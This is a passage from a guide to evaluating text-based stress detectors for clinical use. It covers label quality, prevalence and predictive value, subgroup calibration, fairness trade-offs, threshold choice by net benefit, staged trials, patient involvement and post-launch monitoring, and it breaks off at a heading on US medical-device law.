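The labels are the audit's main weakness. The Reddit comments and tweets were labelled for emotions, not stress, so Pall and Yadav counted angry posts as stress, fearful ones as anxiety and sad ones as depression. They would have marked a model wrong for correctly detecting no stress in an angry comment about a referee. They regrouped the labels in three other ways and found similar falls. But every version still counted anger as a sign of a mental health problem, so this check can't rule out the labels as a cause.

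The labels may also explain some of the gain from further training. The largest gain, from 0.611 to 0.961 on just 286 tweets, was in a model already trained to recognise emotions. It may have mostly learned to label anger as "stress". The texts also differed in length, with Kaggle posts averaging 118 words, Reddit comments 14 and tweets 19.

The audit also reports large fairness gaps, but the "groups" it compares are platforms, so these figures aren't evidence about racial or sexual minorities. It shows that a near-perfect score on held-out posts doesn't guarantee good performance elsewhere. It is still unknown how much a stress detector's performance would drop in a clinic.

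*StressRoBERTa* (2025) reports more encouraging F1 scores, 81% on Dreaddit and 82% on Twitter, for a model first trained on forums about depression, anxiety and PTSD. But Dreaddit also includes posts about anxiety and PTSD, so it is not a completely new setting for the model. A clinic should also ask whether the developers trained the model on labelled examples from the platforms they tested it on. If they did, the scores partly reflect how well it handles unseen examples from a familiar platform, not how well it handles a new one.

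### Tests on patients' own words

*Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant recent clinical test. Psychiatrists interviewed 101 cancer patients in South Korea and rated 39 items, such as psychiatric symptoms and how much they interfered with daily life. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are all now old models, then rated the same items from the Korean transcripts. In detecting symptoms that the psychiatrists considered clinically significant, the models had a sensitivity of 83% to 88%, a specificity of 93% to 96% and a positive predictive value of 73% to 82%.

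These are good results, but the conditions were favourable. The psychiatrists ran structured interviews that covered the symptoms, assistants corrected the transcripts by hand, and the models received the excerpt in which each symptom came up. A message to a clinic contains much less information. The patients were also 87% women, and 69% had breast cancer. When the models were clearly wrong, it was most often because they misjudged whether a symptom was severe enough to count. Claude and Gemini rated more symptoms per patient as significant than the psychiatrists did, while GPT-4o's count did not differ significantly from theirs.

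Patients' own writing may also give some indication of their distress. *Analysing Emotional Well-Being in Cancer Patients* found that a BERT-based score for short texts by cancer outpatients was associated with their answers to a questionnaire on anxiety and depression. But a clinic can't work out from an association how many distressed patients the score would miss.

Models detected depression much less well from short speech transcripts in *Exploring biases related to the use of large language models* (Perez-Toro, Dineley and colleagues, 2025). People in London, Barcelona and Amsterdam described something they were looking forward to, usually in about 30 words, and software transcribed the recordings. On data with equal numbers of people with high and low symptoms, seven models had balanced accuracies of 56% to 76%, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers contrast these results with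 F1 scores of 85% to 96% that others have reported on social media.

The paper also concludes that the models generally did best in English, but in this comparison six of the seven did better in Spanish. Each test set had only about 31 recordings, too few to rank the languages.

### Other languages and translation

A clinic with patients who write in another language can run the detector on the original text or translate it first. The better choice seems to depend on the language and the model.

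*Lost without translation* (Shivaprakash, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models' numerical representations of 247 phrases separated four states: depression, normal mood and two kinds of mania. People in India use these phrases, collected in 11 languages, to describe their mood. With the original scripts and a model built for Indian languages, 31% of phrases ended up in the right group, about the same as labelling every phrase as depression. After bilingual psychiatrists translated the phrases into English, a Google model grouped 81% correctly. Machine translation by Gemini led to a similar result, 80%, but translation tools designed for Indian languages did much worse. The sample is small, and most phrases came from self-described mental health professionals recalling how patients talk.

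Other models handle untranslated text better. Kim's team used Korean transcripts directly. *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity Scores* reports that a model scored interviews with people at risk of schizophrenia comparably well from transcripts in other languages, mostly Spanish or Korean, but the correlation between predicted and true scores was only about 0.54.

A change of language can also shift a model's judgements in one direction. Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o and Qwen3 to rate the severity of the writer's depression from the same social media posts in English and in machine-translated Chinese. GPT-4o's accuracy was similar in both languages, at 44.6% in English and 43.3% in Chinese. But it underestimated severity for 43 posts in Chinese that it did not underestimate in English, and the reverse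 happened for only 11. For Qwen3, the figures were 46 and 17. A threshold chosen for English messages could therefore miss more people who write in Chinese, even if overall accuracy is similar.

Translated posts don't show how Chinese speakers describe depression themselves. A clinic should test the detector on messages that its patients wrote in their own language, compare the results with those for translated versions, and report sensitivity and specificity separately for each language.

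### How prevalence changes the meaning of a flag

Positive predictive value falls as stress becomes rarer. The table shows how far it falls for a detector with 80% sensitivity and 75% specificity.

| Share who are stressed | Correct flags per 1,000 people | False alarms per 1,000 people | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% (as in Dreaddit) | 416 | 120 | 78% |
| 20% | 160 | 200 | 44% |
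| 10% | 80 | 225 | 26% |
| 5% | 40 | 238 | 14% |

When 10% of patients are stressed, nearly three in four flags are wrong. The clinic therefore needs to know how common stress is among its own patients, which it can estimate by giving a stress questionnaire to a random sample. Counting flags won't work because the count includes false alarms and leaves out stressed patients the detector missed.

Prevalence also affects calibration. If the only difference between the training data and the clinic is how common stress is, there is a simple correction:

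new odds = old odds × (odds of stress in the clinic / odds of stress in the training data)

Lowering the stressed share from 52.3% to 10% multiplies the odds of stress by about 0.10, so a score of 50% becomes 9% and a score of 80% becomes 29%. But this correction assumes that stressed people write the same way in both settings, and that unstressed people do too. Patients probably write to a clinic differently from how they post on Reddit, so the developer should check the corrected scores against real outcomes.

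### Checking calibration within subgroups

A detector can be well calibrated overall but score one group too low and another too high. Suppose that among people who score 20%, 20% of majority patients and 35% of minority patients are stressed. If the clinic flags everyone above 20%, minority patients need a higher real risk than majority patients to be flagged. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) describes this as a common threshold with a different effective level for each group.

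To check calibration, the developer needs scores and questionnaire results for the same patients, and can then do the following in each subgroup:

1. Compare the average score with the share of people who are stressed. If the average is 12% and 20% are stressed, the scores are too low overall.
2. Sort people into bands by score, such as 10% to 20%, and make the same comparison in each band. The scores can be right on average but too high at one end and too low at the other.
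3. Look most closely at the scores near the planned threshold, where an error is most likely to change who gets a call.

Small groups can look badly calibrated by chance, and *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) warns against comparing groups of different sizes for this reason. Suppose everyone in a band has a true risk of 30% and a score of 30%. The observed share will differ from 30% by about 11 points on average if the band has ten people, and by about 1 point if it has 1,000. A developer can make the comparison fairer by repeatedly drawing samples from the larger group that match the smaller group's size.

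Leaving group membership out of a model can cause miscalibration. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, built models to predict diabetes in 477,558 people in the UK. The version without ethnicity underestimated the risk for Asian and Black people and was less useful for the Asian group. *Designing equitable algorithms* gives a similar example, in which leaving out race and ethnicity would deny screening to nearly 14% of Asian patients who could expect to benefit from it. About 9% of White patients would be screened although they could expect to be worse off for it. Diabetes has a clear test, but with stress, an apparent difference between groups may come from the questionnaire used to measure it.

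Calibration is also only as good as the labels, as the accurate but biased cost predictions in Obermeyer's study show.

### Why a detector can't be equally fair on every measure

Suppose stress affects 20% of one group and 10% of another, and the detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 75% in both. By the table above, its positive predictive value is 44% in the first group and 26% in the second. Flags for the second group are wrong more often, even though the detector's error rates are the same in both groups.

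The developer could try to equalise the predictive values instead. These quantities are linked by:

false alarm rate = *P* / (1 − *P*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity

*P* is the share of the group that is stressed. Raising the second group's positive predictive value to 44% while keeping sensitivity at 80% requires a false alarm rate of 11%, compared with 25% in the first group. Chouldechova proved the general result in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a study of tools that predict reoffending. When prevalence differs between groups, an imperfect test with equal predictive values must have unequal false alarm rates, unequal miss rates or both.

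Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three goals: calibration within each group, the same average score for stressed people in each group, and the same average score for people who aren't stressed. Call these two averages *x* and *y*. In a calibrated detector, a group's average score equals its prevalence, so:

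*P* = *P* · *x* + (1 − *P*) · *y*, which means *y* / (1 − *x*) = *P* / (1 − *P*)

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, *P* must be the same too. The only exception is a perfect detector, which gives every stressed person a score of 1 and everyone else 0.

So an unequal error rate doesn't always mean that a detector misreads a group. The example below uses two invented groups of 1,000 people each, with perfectly calibrated scores and the same 20% threshold.

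| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 60% risk (flagged) | 200 | 100 |
| People with a 10% risk (not flagged) | 800 | 900 |
| Stressed people | 200 | 150 |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 40% |

Sensitivity is lower in group B because more of its stressed people have low scores. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) argues on these grounds that differences in error rates often reflect how risk is distributed in each group more than the quality of the decisions. The suicide models described earlier may be an example of this.

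But a calibrated detector can also fail a group completely. Suppose 150 of 1,000 people in group C are stressed, but the detector can't interpret the group's writing and gives everyone a score of 15%. The scores are calibrated, yet the detector flags nobody. The problem shows in the AUC, which is 0.50 in group C and 0.68 in group B. A developer should report calibration, AUC, sensitivity and specificity for each group, and ask people who know the group to read a sample of the missed messages. If they can easily see stress that the detector missed, the distribution of risk doesn't fully explain the misses.

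### Choosing a threshold from the costs of errors

The right threshold depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss is *k* times as bad, flagging someone with risk *p* has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, and not flagging them has an expected cost of *k* · *p*. Flagging is better when *p* is above:

threshold = 1 / (1 + *k*)

For example, *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* calculates that if missing a cancer is four times as bad as doing an unnecessary procedure, the threshold should be 20%. The 50% threshold common in research treats both errors as equally bad, which is probably wrong for most clinics.

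Clinicians may find it easier to set the threshold by saying how many people they would be willing to phone to reach one who is stressed. If the answer is five, the threshold is 20%. The threshold should be lower if the follow-up works well, and higher if a false alarm could do serious harm, such as revealing a teenager's sexuality to his parents or bringing police to someone's door. Patients from the affected groups should help set it, because clinicians may not know how a false alarm would harm them.

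Net benefit uses the same costs to judge whether a detector is worth using at all. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain it as a kind of profit, in which correct flags are income and false alarms are spending:

net benefit = correct flags / *n* − (false alarms / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

Here *n* is the number of people screened and *t* is the threshold. The clinic compares the detector's net benefit with that of flagging nobody, which is zero, and that of flagging everyone, which in practice could mean asking every patient about stress. The next table gives net benefit per 1,000 patients in a clinic where 10% of patients are stressed. The detector outputs only "yes" or "no" and has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 75%.

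| How much worse a miss is | Threshold | Detector | Flag everyone | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 33% | −33 | −350 | Flag nobody |
| 4 times | 20% | 24 | −125 | Detector |
| 9 times | 10% | 55 | 0 | Detector |
| 40 times | 2.4% | 74 | 78 | Flag everyone |

This detector is worth using only if a miss is between about 3 and 34 times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm leads to no more than an extra question at an appointment, asking everyone may be better. A detector that outputs scores can do better than this table suggests, because the clinic can adjust the threshold to suit the relative harm of misses and false alarms. Since people may disagree about that relative harm, it helps to calculate net benefit over a range of thresholds. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* does this for opioid misuse screening,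 with thresholds from 5% to 50%.

Evaluators should also calculate net benefit for each subgroup. If sensitivity were 60% for a minority group and everything else stayed the same, the net benefit at a threshold of 20% would fall from 24 to about 4 per 1,000, so the detector would be barely worth using for that group.

Choosing by overall net benefit can lead to the wrong decision when one group gains more from help than another. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness*, give an example with two groups of equal size. Treatment raises ill people's quality of life from 34 to 94 points in the first group, but only to 79 in the second. The model detects 90% of ill people in the first group and 98% in the second. Overall net benefit is slightly higher with the model than with treating everyone, but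 total quality of life is slightly lower, because most of the ill people the model misses are in the group that gains more from treatment. The same could happen with stress if minority patients have fewer other sources of help. Wang and colleagues consider it a warning sign when using the model gives the higher net benefit in one group but not in another.

### One threshold or several

The main argument for a single threshold is that people with the same risk should get the same response. In the example with groups A and B, raising group B's sensitivity from 40% to 60% would require finding 30 more stressed people among those with a 10% risk. To do that, the clinic would have to flag about 300 people, and 270 of these would be false alarms. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, this would harm group B more than it helps.

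This argument assumes that a given score means the same thing in each group. If it doesn't, the clinic could correct the difference with separate thresholds, but recalibrating the scores would usually be better because it corrects them at every level and would let the clinic keep one threshold.

A stronger argument for separate thresholds is that a miss may be worse for minority patients if they are less likely to get help elsewhere. Suppose a miss is six times as bad as a false alarm for minority patients and four times as bad for majority patients. The thresholds would then be 14% and 20%. But access to other care varies within both groups, so a clinic could instead use a lower threshold for anyone without a regular doctor. This would address the lack of care directly, and patients wouldn't have to disclose their race or sexuality. Whether a clinic may use race in such a decision is also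 a legal question.

Separate thresholds may also be justified when there isn't enough help for everyone above the ideal threshold. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues studied this using a lung cancer model for 480,488 people, assuming that only 3% or 1% of them could have a scan. Giving more of the scans to people in the most deprived fifth of areas noticeably increased that group's benefit and barely reduced the benefit to the population as a whole. The same may be true of counselling places, but a clinic would need to check this with its own data.

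Adjusting thresholds may work better than training a model to be fair. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared the two approaches in health care in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*. According to a summary in *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they found that adding fairness to the training objective typically brought no greater net benefit, and they recommend adjusting the threshold after training. This is a reason to be cautious about the worst-group training described earlier, although a better threshold can't make up for labels that miss stress in one group.

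Changing the threshold won't help if the detector can't distinguish stressed from unstressed patients in a group. With an AUC of 0.50, raising sensitivity from 60% to 80% also raises the false alarm rate from 60% to 80%. That group needs a better detector or a different way of being asked about stress.

Whichever approach the clinic takes, it should recalibrate the scores and choose the threshold on one set of validation patients, then test the final version on another.

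## Try the detector in real care and keep watching it

Tests on stored messages can't show what staff will do with a detector's flags or whether patients will want the help that follows. A clinic should therefore introduce it in stages, starting with a silent trial and then a small live study under close supervision. A randomised trial comes next, and monitoring continues for as long as the detector is in use. The clinic should record the same things in each subgroup throughout:

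| Recorded in each subgroup | Silent trial | Live study | Randomised trial | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged or missed | A sample of patients | A sample | A sample in both arms | A regular sample |
| Contacted by staff | Ordinary care only | Everyone flagged | Both arms | Everyone flagged |
| Accepted help | Ordinary care only | Everyone contacted | Both arms | Everyone contacted |
| Received treatment | Ordinary care only | Everyone who accepted | Both arms | Everyone who accepted |
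| Improved | Ordinary care only | No comparison group | Both arms | No comparison group |
| Harmed by a false alarm | Nobody acts on flags | Every case | Every case | Every case |

### The silent trial

In a silent trial, the detector scores live messages, but nobody who treats the patients sees the scores. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes an example from a children's hospital in Toronto, where a model used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on held-out images but 0.50 on new patients, because it classified every kidney as needing surgery.

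The team first suspected that the new patients were too young for the model, but adding age and the side of the kidney barely helped. The main cause was the format of the image files. Saving the new images in the same format as the old ones raised the AUC to 0.85, and a retrained model reached 0.91 in a second silent trial. The failure harmed nobody, because no doctor had seen the predictions. A stress detector might fail similarly if a clinic's software cut long messages short or removed emoji.

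Kwong and colleagues also report a sensitivity above 90% in every subgroup they could measure, including 100% for girls. But the test data included only six scans of girls' kidneys that needed surgery, so the exact 95% confidence interval for girls runs from 54% to 100%. A silent trial of a stress detector therefore needs as many stressed patients per subgroup as any other test of sensitivity.

To find missed patients, the clinic has to give a stress questionnaire to a sample of both flagged and unflagged people soon after they write. It should also record which stressed patients staff had already noticed, because the reach formula uses the share found by ordinary care. That share is hard to measure once staff can see flags and may rely on them. If a questionnaire shows that someone is in danger, a clinician must act, even though this slightly changes the care the trial is meant to observe.

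A silent trial also lets the clinic count flags before staff have to respond to them. *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts* notes that the added work depends on the threshold, how staff handle repeated alerts for the same patient, and how many of the risks staff already knew about.

### A small live study

In the next stage, a few clinicians see the flags and read each message before anyone contacts the patient. Ordinary care continues for everyone else. This stage can reveal practical problems and some harms, but it can't show that the detector helps patients, because many would have improved without it.

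The largest live study of text-based detection tested a detector for crises such as suicidal thoughts and domestic violence, not stress. Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, ran it on 102,471 messages that 32,803 patients sent to Cerebral, a US telehealth company, in October 2022. A filter picked out messages containing any of 275 words and phrases, and a logistic regression then scored those messages. Specialists typically reviewed flagged messages within 8 to 13 minutes of the patient sending them. Before the detector, the average response took over nine hours.

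The reported sensitivity of 97.5% is probably too high, because the study counted a crisis message as a correct negative if both the detector and staff missed it. Company policy required staff to pass every crisis to the specialists, which should have caught many of the detector's misses. But if staff were worse at recognising distress in one group, the detector's misses in that group would be the least likely to be counted. The response times are also incomplete, since they cover only messages that the detector flagged.

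Reading a random sample of unflagged messages would be of limited use for finding missed crises, because crises are so rare. Even if reviewers found none in 1,000 messages, the detector could still have missed about 300 crises that month. Stress is common enough for sampling to work. If 10% of patients are stressed and the detector has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 75%, about 29 of every 1,000 unflagged patients are stressed.

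Swaminathan and colleagues tested one subgroup, patients aged 18 to 21, because young people may use different slang. Sensitivity was 98%, with an interval from 87% to almost 100%. They didn't report results by race or measure whether patients' health improved.

A more recent study, *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026), followed people after they were flagged for suicide risk. Adults recruited online used a mental health chatbot called Sona. In the first phase, their answers to the PHQ-9 question about suicidal thoughts could trigger an alert. In the second, a large language model, Claude Opus 4.7, also read each finished conversation for signs of risk. Clinicians typically began trying to reach flagged people within minutes.

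| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 624 | 650 |
| People with an alert | 81 | 172 |
| People reached by a clinician | 25 (31%) | 73 (42%) |

More than half the people with an alert never spoke or wrote to a clinician, though every alert had arrived. In a separate set of labelled conversations, the language model caught all 58 with active suicidal thoughts and wrongly flagged 2 of the 309 others. Better detection would therefore have done little for most of the people staff couldn't reach.

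The first phase also shows why improvement should be judged against a comparison group. Of the 47 people with an alert who answered the question again after 30 days, 22 no longer reported suicidal thoughts, even though staff had reached fewer than a third of all the people with alerts.

Glasner and colleagues report that in the second phase, the first questionnaire triggered an alert for 30% of Hispanic, 20% of White and 18% of Black participants. They don't report whom staff reached in each group, so readers can't tell whether Hispanic participants, who triggered alerts most often, also got the most help.

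### From flag to treatment

Small losses at each step can add up to a large gap. In this invented live study, the detector flags 200 people in each group:

| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 200 |
| Staff tried to contact | 180 | 150 |
| Reached | 126 | 90 |
| Accepted help | 88 | 54 |
| Started treatment | 70 | 38 |
| Improved | 35 | 19 |
| Harmed by a false alarm | 2 | 5 |

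No step has a gap of more than 15 percentage points, but flagged majority patients are nearly twice as likely to start treatment. Treatment works equally well for both groups, and half of the treated patients in each group improve. The difference in harm, 5 cases against 2, could easily be due to chance. Serious harms are too rare to compare statistically in a small study, so someone should investigate each one.

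Losses like these happen in ordinary services. *Variations by ethnicity in referral and treatment pathways for IAPT service users* studied talking therapy services in South London. After referral, most ethnic minority groups were less likely than White British people to get an assessment, and those assessed were less likely to get a treatment session.

This matters for the most encouraging result on access. *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment* (Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2023) studied 129,400 people who referred themselves to 28 NHS talking therapy services. Referrals rose by 15% in services that introduced a chatbot for self-referral and by 6% in matched services that didn't. In the chatbot services, they rose by 31% among ethnic minorities, 30% among bisexual people and 235% among non-binary people, although a large percentage rise can come from a small starting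 number. Most of the researchers worked for the chatbot's maker.

But not every referral leads to treatment. A 24% fall in the share of ethnic minority referrals that lead to treatment would cancel out the 31% gain.

### What staff do with flags

Staff can create a gap between groups that the detector doesn't have. Suppose its sensitivity is 80% in both groups, but staff dismiss 10% of correct flags for majority patients and 30% for minority patients. Stress is then recognized in 72% of stressed majority patients and 56% of stressed minority patients. Staff can also remove a gap. If the detector finds 80% of stressed majority patients and 60% of stressed minority patients, and a nurse asks about stress and finds half of the minority patients the detector missed, both groups end up at 80%.

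Staff can override more flags for one group without being biased, because the detector raises more false alarms in that group. Suppose each group has 100 flags, of which 60 are correct in the majority and 40 in the minority. If staff override three-quarters of the false flags and a tenth of the correct ones in both groups, they override 36 majority flags and 49 minority flags, even though they judge flags equally well in both groups. To tell whether bias or false alarms explain a difference, the clinic should give the stress questionnaire to a random sample of patients whose flags staff overrode.

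The method of contact also matters. Glasner's team added text messages in the second phase, and 28 of its 98 successful contacts came that way. The improvement may have had other causes, since the team also extended its hours and recruited people with more symptoms. Still, if one group is less likely to answer calls from unknown numbers, a clinic that only phones will reach fewer people in that group.

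Staff also decide when to involve the police. One participant in Glasner's study texted about having suicidal thoughts and a plan, then declined a safety assessment. A clinician asked the county crisis service for a welfare check, and police officers visited. The participant denied intending suicide and stayed at home. The clinician had good reason to worry, but a clinic should review such decisions by race because of the racial differences in coercion described earlier.

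### The randomised trial

A randomised trial can show whether letting staff see the flags changes what happens to patients. The detector scores everyone, but a computer decides at random whose flags staff can see. Researchers then compare flagged patients in the two arms, who should be alike except for what staff saw. They should also follow unflagged patients, in case staff treat the absence of a flag as reassurance.

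The closest completed trial tested a model that used health records rather than patients' writing. In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of telling staff in neurology clinics that a patient was at raised risk of a suicide attempt. The hospital had run the model silently since 2019, according to *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning*. The trial covered 596 appointments. Clinicians decided to screen the patient in 42% of appointments with a pop-up alert, compared with 4% of those where the same warning appeared only as an icon in the patient's record.

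The model and threshold were the same in both arms, so the display alone changed the response tenfold. An effect that large could easily outweigh a difference in accuracy between groups. The trial can't show whether staff responded equally to each group, because only 17 of the 561 patients were recorded as Black, and race was unknown for 41%. It also can't show whether the alerts prevented suicide attempts or episodes of suicidal thoughts, because it had no arm without alerts and none were recorded in either arm within 30 days.

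Testing whether a detector helps one group more than another takes a much larger trial than testing whether it helps overall. Suppose 40% of flagged patients normally get treatment, and making the flags visible raises this to 50%. A trial would need about 770 flagged patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. To have the same chance of detecting that treatment rises by 10 points only among majority patients, it would need about 3,040, half of them from the minority. Several clinics would probably have to run the trial together.

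If the same clinician sees patients in both arms, the flags may also make that clinician more alert to stress in patients whose flags are hidden. Randomising whole clinics avoids this but requires even more patients.

### The evidence so far

Tests of speech-based detection are less advanced than tests of text-based detection. In *Evaluation of an AI-based voice biomarker tool*, Mazur, Costantino and colleagues (2025) tested software that detects depression from the sound of a person's voice. In recordings from over 14,000 adults in the US and Canada, the tool had a sensitivity of 71% and a specificity of 74%. It gave an uncertain result for another 20% of people and recommended that a clinician evaluate them. Women made up 78% of the false positives and 66% of the false negatives. This suggests the tool flags women too readily and misses men, but these percentages aren't error rates, which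 also depend on how many men and women with and without depression took part.

*Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* (Karlin, Henry and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a model that uses both the words and the sound of speech. The study was retrospective, so it didn't test how the model affects care.

| Study | What it tested | Design | People | Results by subgroup |
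|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swaminathan and colleagues | Crisis detection in messages | Live, before and after | 32,803 | Accuracy for ages 18 to 21 |
| Glasner and colleagues | Suicide alerts in a chatbot | Live, no comparison group | 1,274 | Positive screens, not contact or treatment |
| Habicht and colleagues | Self-referral chatbot | Live, matched services | 129,400 | Referrals, not treatment |
| Walsh and colleagues | Suicide alerts from health records | Randomised | 561 | None |
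| Mazur and colleagues | Depression detection from voice | Accuracy test outside care | Over 14,000 | Demographics of people misclassified |

None of these studies tested a stress detector, and none measured whether the tool improved patients' health in each subgroup. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues) found 86 trials of clinical AI in general, 81% of which reported a positive main result. Most of that work is on medical images, and the trials reported little about patients' demographics.

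### Reporting guidelines

Reporting guidelines list what researchers should disclose about a study. A different one fits each stage.

| Guideline | Where it fits | What it asks about subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Building and validating a risk score, including in a silent trial | Known health inequalities, any steps taken on fairness, and performance in key subgroups |
| STARD-AI | Testing a flag against a reference standard | Who is represented in the data, and possible algorithmic bias |
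| PROBAST+AI | Judging someone else's prediction study | Whether its participants, data or analysis could make the results misleading or unfair |
| DECIDE-AI | A small live study | The intended patients, and differences in outcome between subgroups chosen beforehand |
| CONSORT-AI | A randomised trial | Subgroup results, under the general CONSORT rules that it extends |

DECIDE-AI is the most useful of these for studying how staff respond. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* reports that 151 experts helped develop it and that it covers clinical usefulness, safety and human factors. CONSORT-AI adds an analysis of the system's errors, and its companion SPIRIT-AI covers the trial's protocol. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* recommends recording from the start how clinicians act on or override a model's output, before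 the model has proved accurate.

PROBAST+AI is for appraising studies, while the other four are for reporting them. None sets a minimum sensitivity for a subgroup or a limit on the gap between groups, so the clinic has to set its own limits before the results come in. A study can follow its guideline closely and still report that the detector fails Black patients, or that too few of them took part to tell.

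### Patients' part in the decision

The people who choose a detector's settings often aren't the people it will assess. Swaminathan's team asked six clinicians, business leaders and data scientists, but no patients, how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss. The team settled on 20.

Kwong's team did more to involve patients. Patient representatives helped assess the software, and 44 patients or families answered a questionnaire about it, of whom 68% supported using AI in their care. Those who didn't were worried that AI would replace their doctor or felt they knew too little about it. With so few answers, the team couldn't have learned much about any minority group.

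Glasner and colleagues interviewed seven people whom clinicians had contacted. Most were glad that a real person had called, but several were surprised, even some who remembered the app's warning that someone might call. One wanted a separate page at sign-up saying so. Another was uncomfortable giving a stranger their emergency contacts' phone numbers. The team interviewed only people it had reached, so it didn't hear from those who ignored the calls, who may have had stronger objections.

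LGBTQ+ patients may have particular reasons to object. Habicht and colleagues found that people liked referring themselves through a chatbot partly because no human was involved. In *LGBTQ+ experiences of accessing NHS adult mental health services during COVID-19*, bisexual and gender minority participants also preferred to refer themselves, because it felt anonymous and avoided judgement. An unexpected phone call prompted by a flag takes away the patient's choice about whether to make contact. The clinic could instead send a private message offering help and let the patient decide whether to reply, at least when nobody seems to be in danger.

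A clinic should recruit and pay a panel of patients from the affected groups before the silent trial. The panel should include people who have refused help or had bad experiences of care. It should help decide how staff contact patients, what they write in the record and which harms count as serious. After each stage, the panel should see the results for each subgroup and vote on whether to continue, and it should be able to delay the next stage. A few people can't represent everyone in their group, so the clinic still needs the subgroup figures.

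### Monitoring and stopping rules

A detector can get worse after launch as patients, staff or software change. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, found only 18 studies of how clinical AI is evaluated after development, and few of them monitored systems in live use. They conclude that monitoring is more useful when it is tied to a plan for fixing problems. For a stress detector, the plan might look like this:

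| What to watch in each subgroup | How often | Example rule |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients flagged | Monthly | Investigate if it moves by more than a third from the silent trial |
| Shares of flags overridden and of patients reached | Monthly | Change the procedure if a gap of more than 10 points lasts two months |
| Stressed patients missed | After each questionnaire | Investigate when the running total described below reaches 3, and return to silent mode if the problem isn't fixed in 30 days |
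| Serious harm, such as outing a patient | Immediately | Stop that kind of contact after one case, until a review is complete |

These limits are examples, and each clinic should set its own with its patient panel. The clinic should also name someone who can switch the detector off without asking the supplier. Switching it off is safe only if ordinary care can take over, which is another reason for staff to keep asking patients about stress.

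A fall in sensitivity takes a long time to detect in a small subgroup. The clinic in the earlier example has 500 minority patients, 50 of them stressed. If it gives the questionnaire to a random tenth of its patients each year, it will find about five stressed minority patients annually. It needs about 36 for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 80% to 60%, and finding that many would take about seven years. Giving the questionnaire to everyone in the minority group would cut this to about nine months, if they all answered. Even then, a fall to 70% would take nearly three years to detect, so clinics should pool their results.

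A running total can often detect a large fall sooner, because the clinic doesn't have to wait for a fixed number of patients:

1. Start the group's total at 0.
2. When a questionnaire identifies a stressed patient whom the detector missed, add 0.69. When the detector had flagged the patient, subtract 0.29.
3. If the total drops below 0, reset it to 0.
4. Investigate when it reaches 3.

The two numbers are the natural logarithms of 0.40/0.20 and 0.80/0.60. They compare how likely each result is if sensitivity has fallen to 60% with how likely it is if sensitivity is still 80%. Five misses in a row would trigger an investigation. If sensitivity really fell to 60%, an investigation would start after about 22 stressed patients on average, or five months in the clinic that surveys the whole minority group. If it stayed at 80%, a false alarm would occur about once in every 240 stressed patients.

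If a flag leads to help and the patient feels better before answering the questionnaire, the flag will look like a false alarm. The clinic should therefore ask how stressed the patient was on the day they wrote the message.

### When the model changes

Many new detectors run on a large language model that another company maintains and may replace. A new version can be better overall but worse for a small group. Suppose minority patients make up 5% of stressed patients, and an update raises sensitivity from 80% to 84% for the majority but lowers it to 60% for the minority. Overall sensitivity still rises, to 82.8%.

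The clinic should keep a private set of messages with questionnaire results, large enough to test each subgroup, and run the old and new versions of the detector on the whole set. If the new version passes, it should run silently for a few weeks while the old one stays in use. Any change to the model's instructions, the threshold or the form patients use for messages needs the same test. The clinic should also add recent messages to the set from time to time, because the way patients write will change.

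The contract should require the supplier to give notice of updates and keep the old version available during testing. If the supplier withdraws the old version before testing ends, the clinic should switch the detector off and rely on ordinary care until the new version passes.

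## Find out which evaluations the law requires

Most of the tests described so far are voluntary. None of the main health and AI laws in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom sets a minimum sensitivity for a minority group. The laws' requirements depend largely on what the developer says the detector is for.

This section uses the example of an app that reads patients' messages to a clinic and flags those that suggest stress. A nurse reads each flagged message and decides whether to phone the patient. The US rules below are current as of summer 2026, and the EU and UK rules as of the end of 2025. Governments were revising several of them, so a developer should check for changes before launch.

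### When a US stress detector is a medical device

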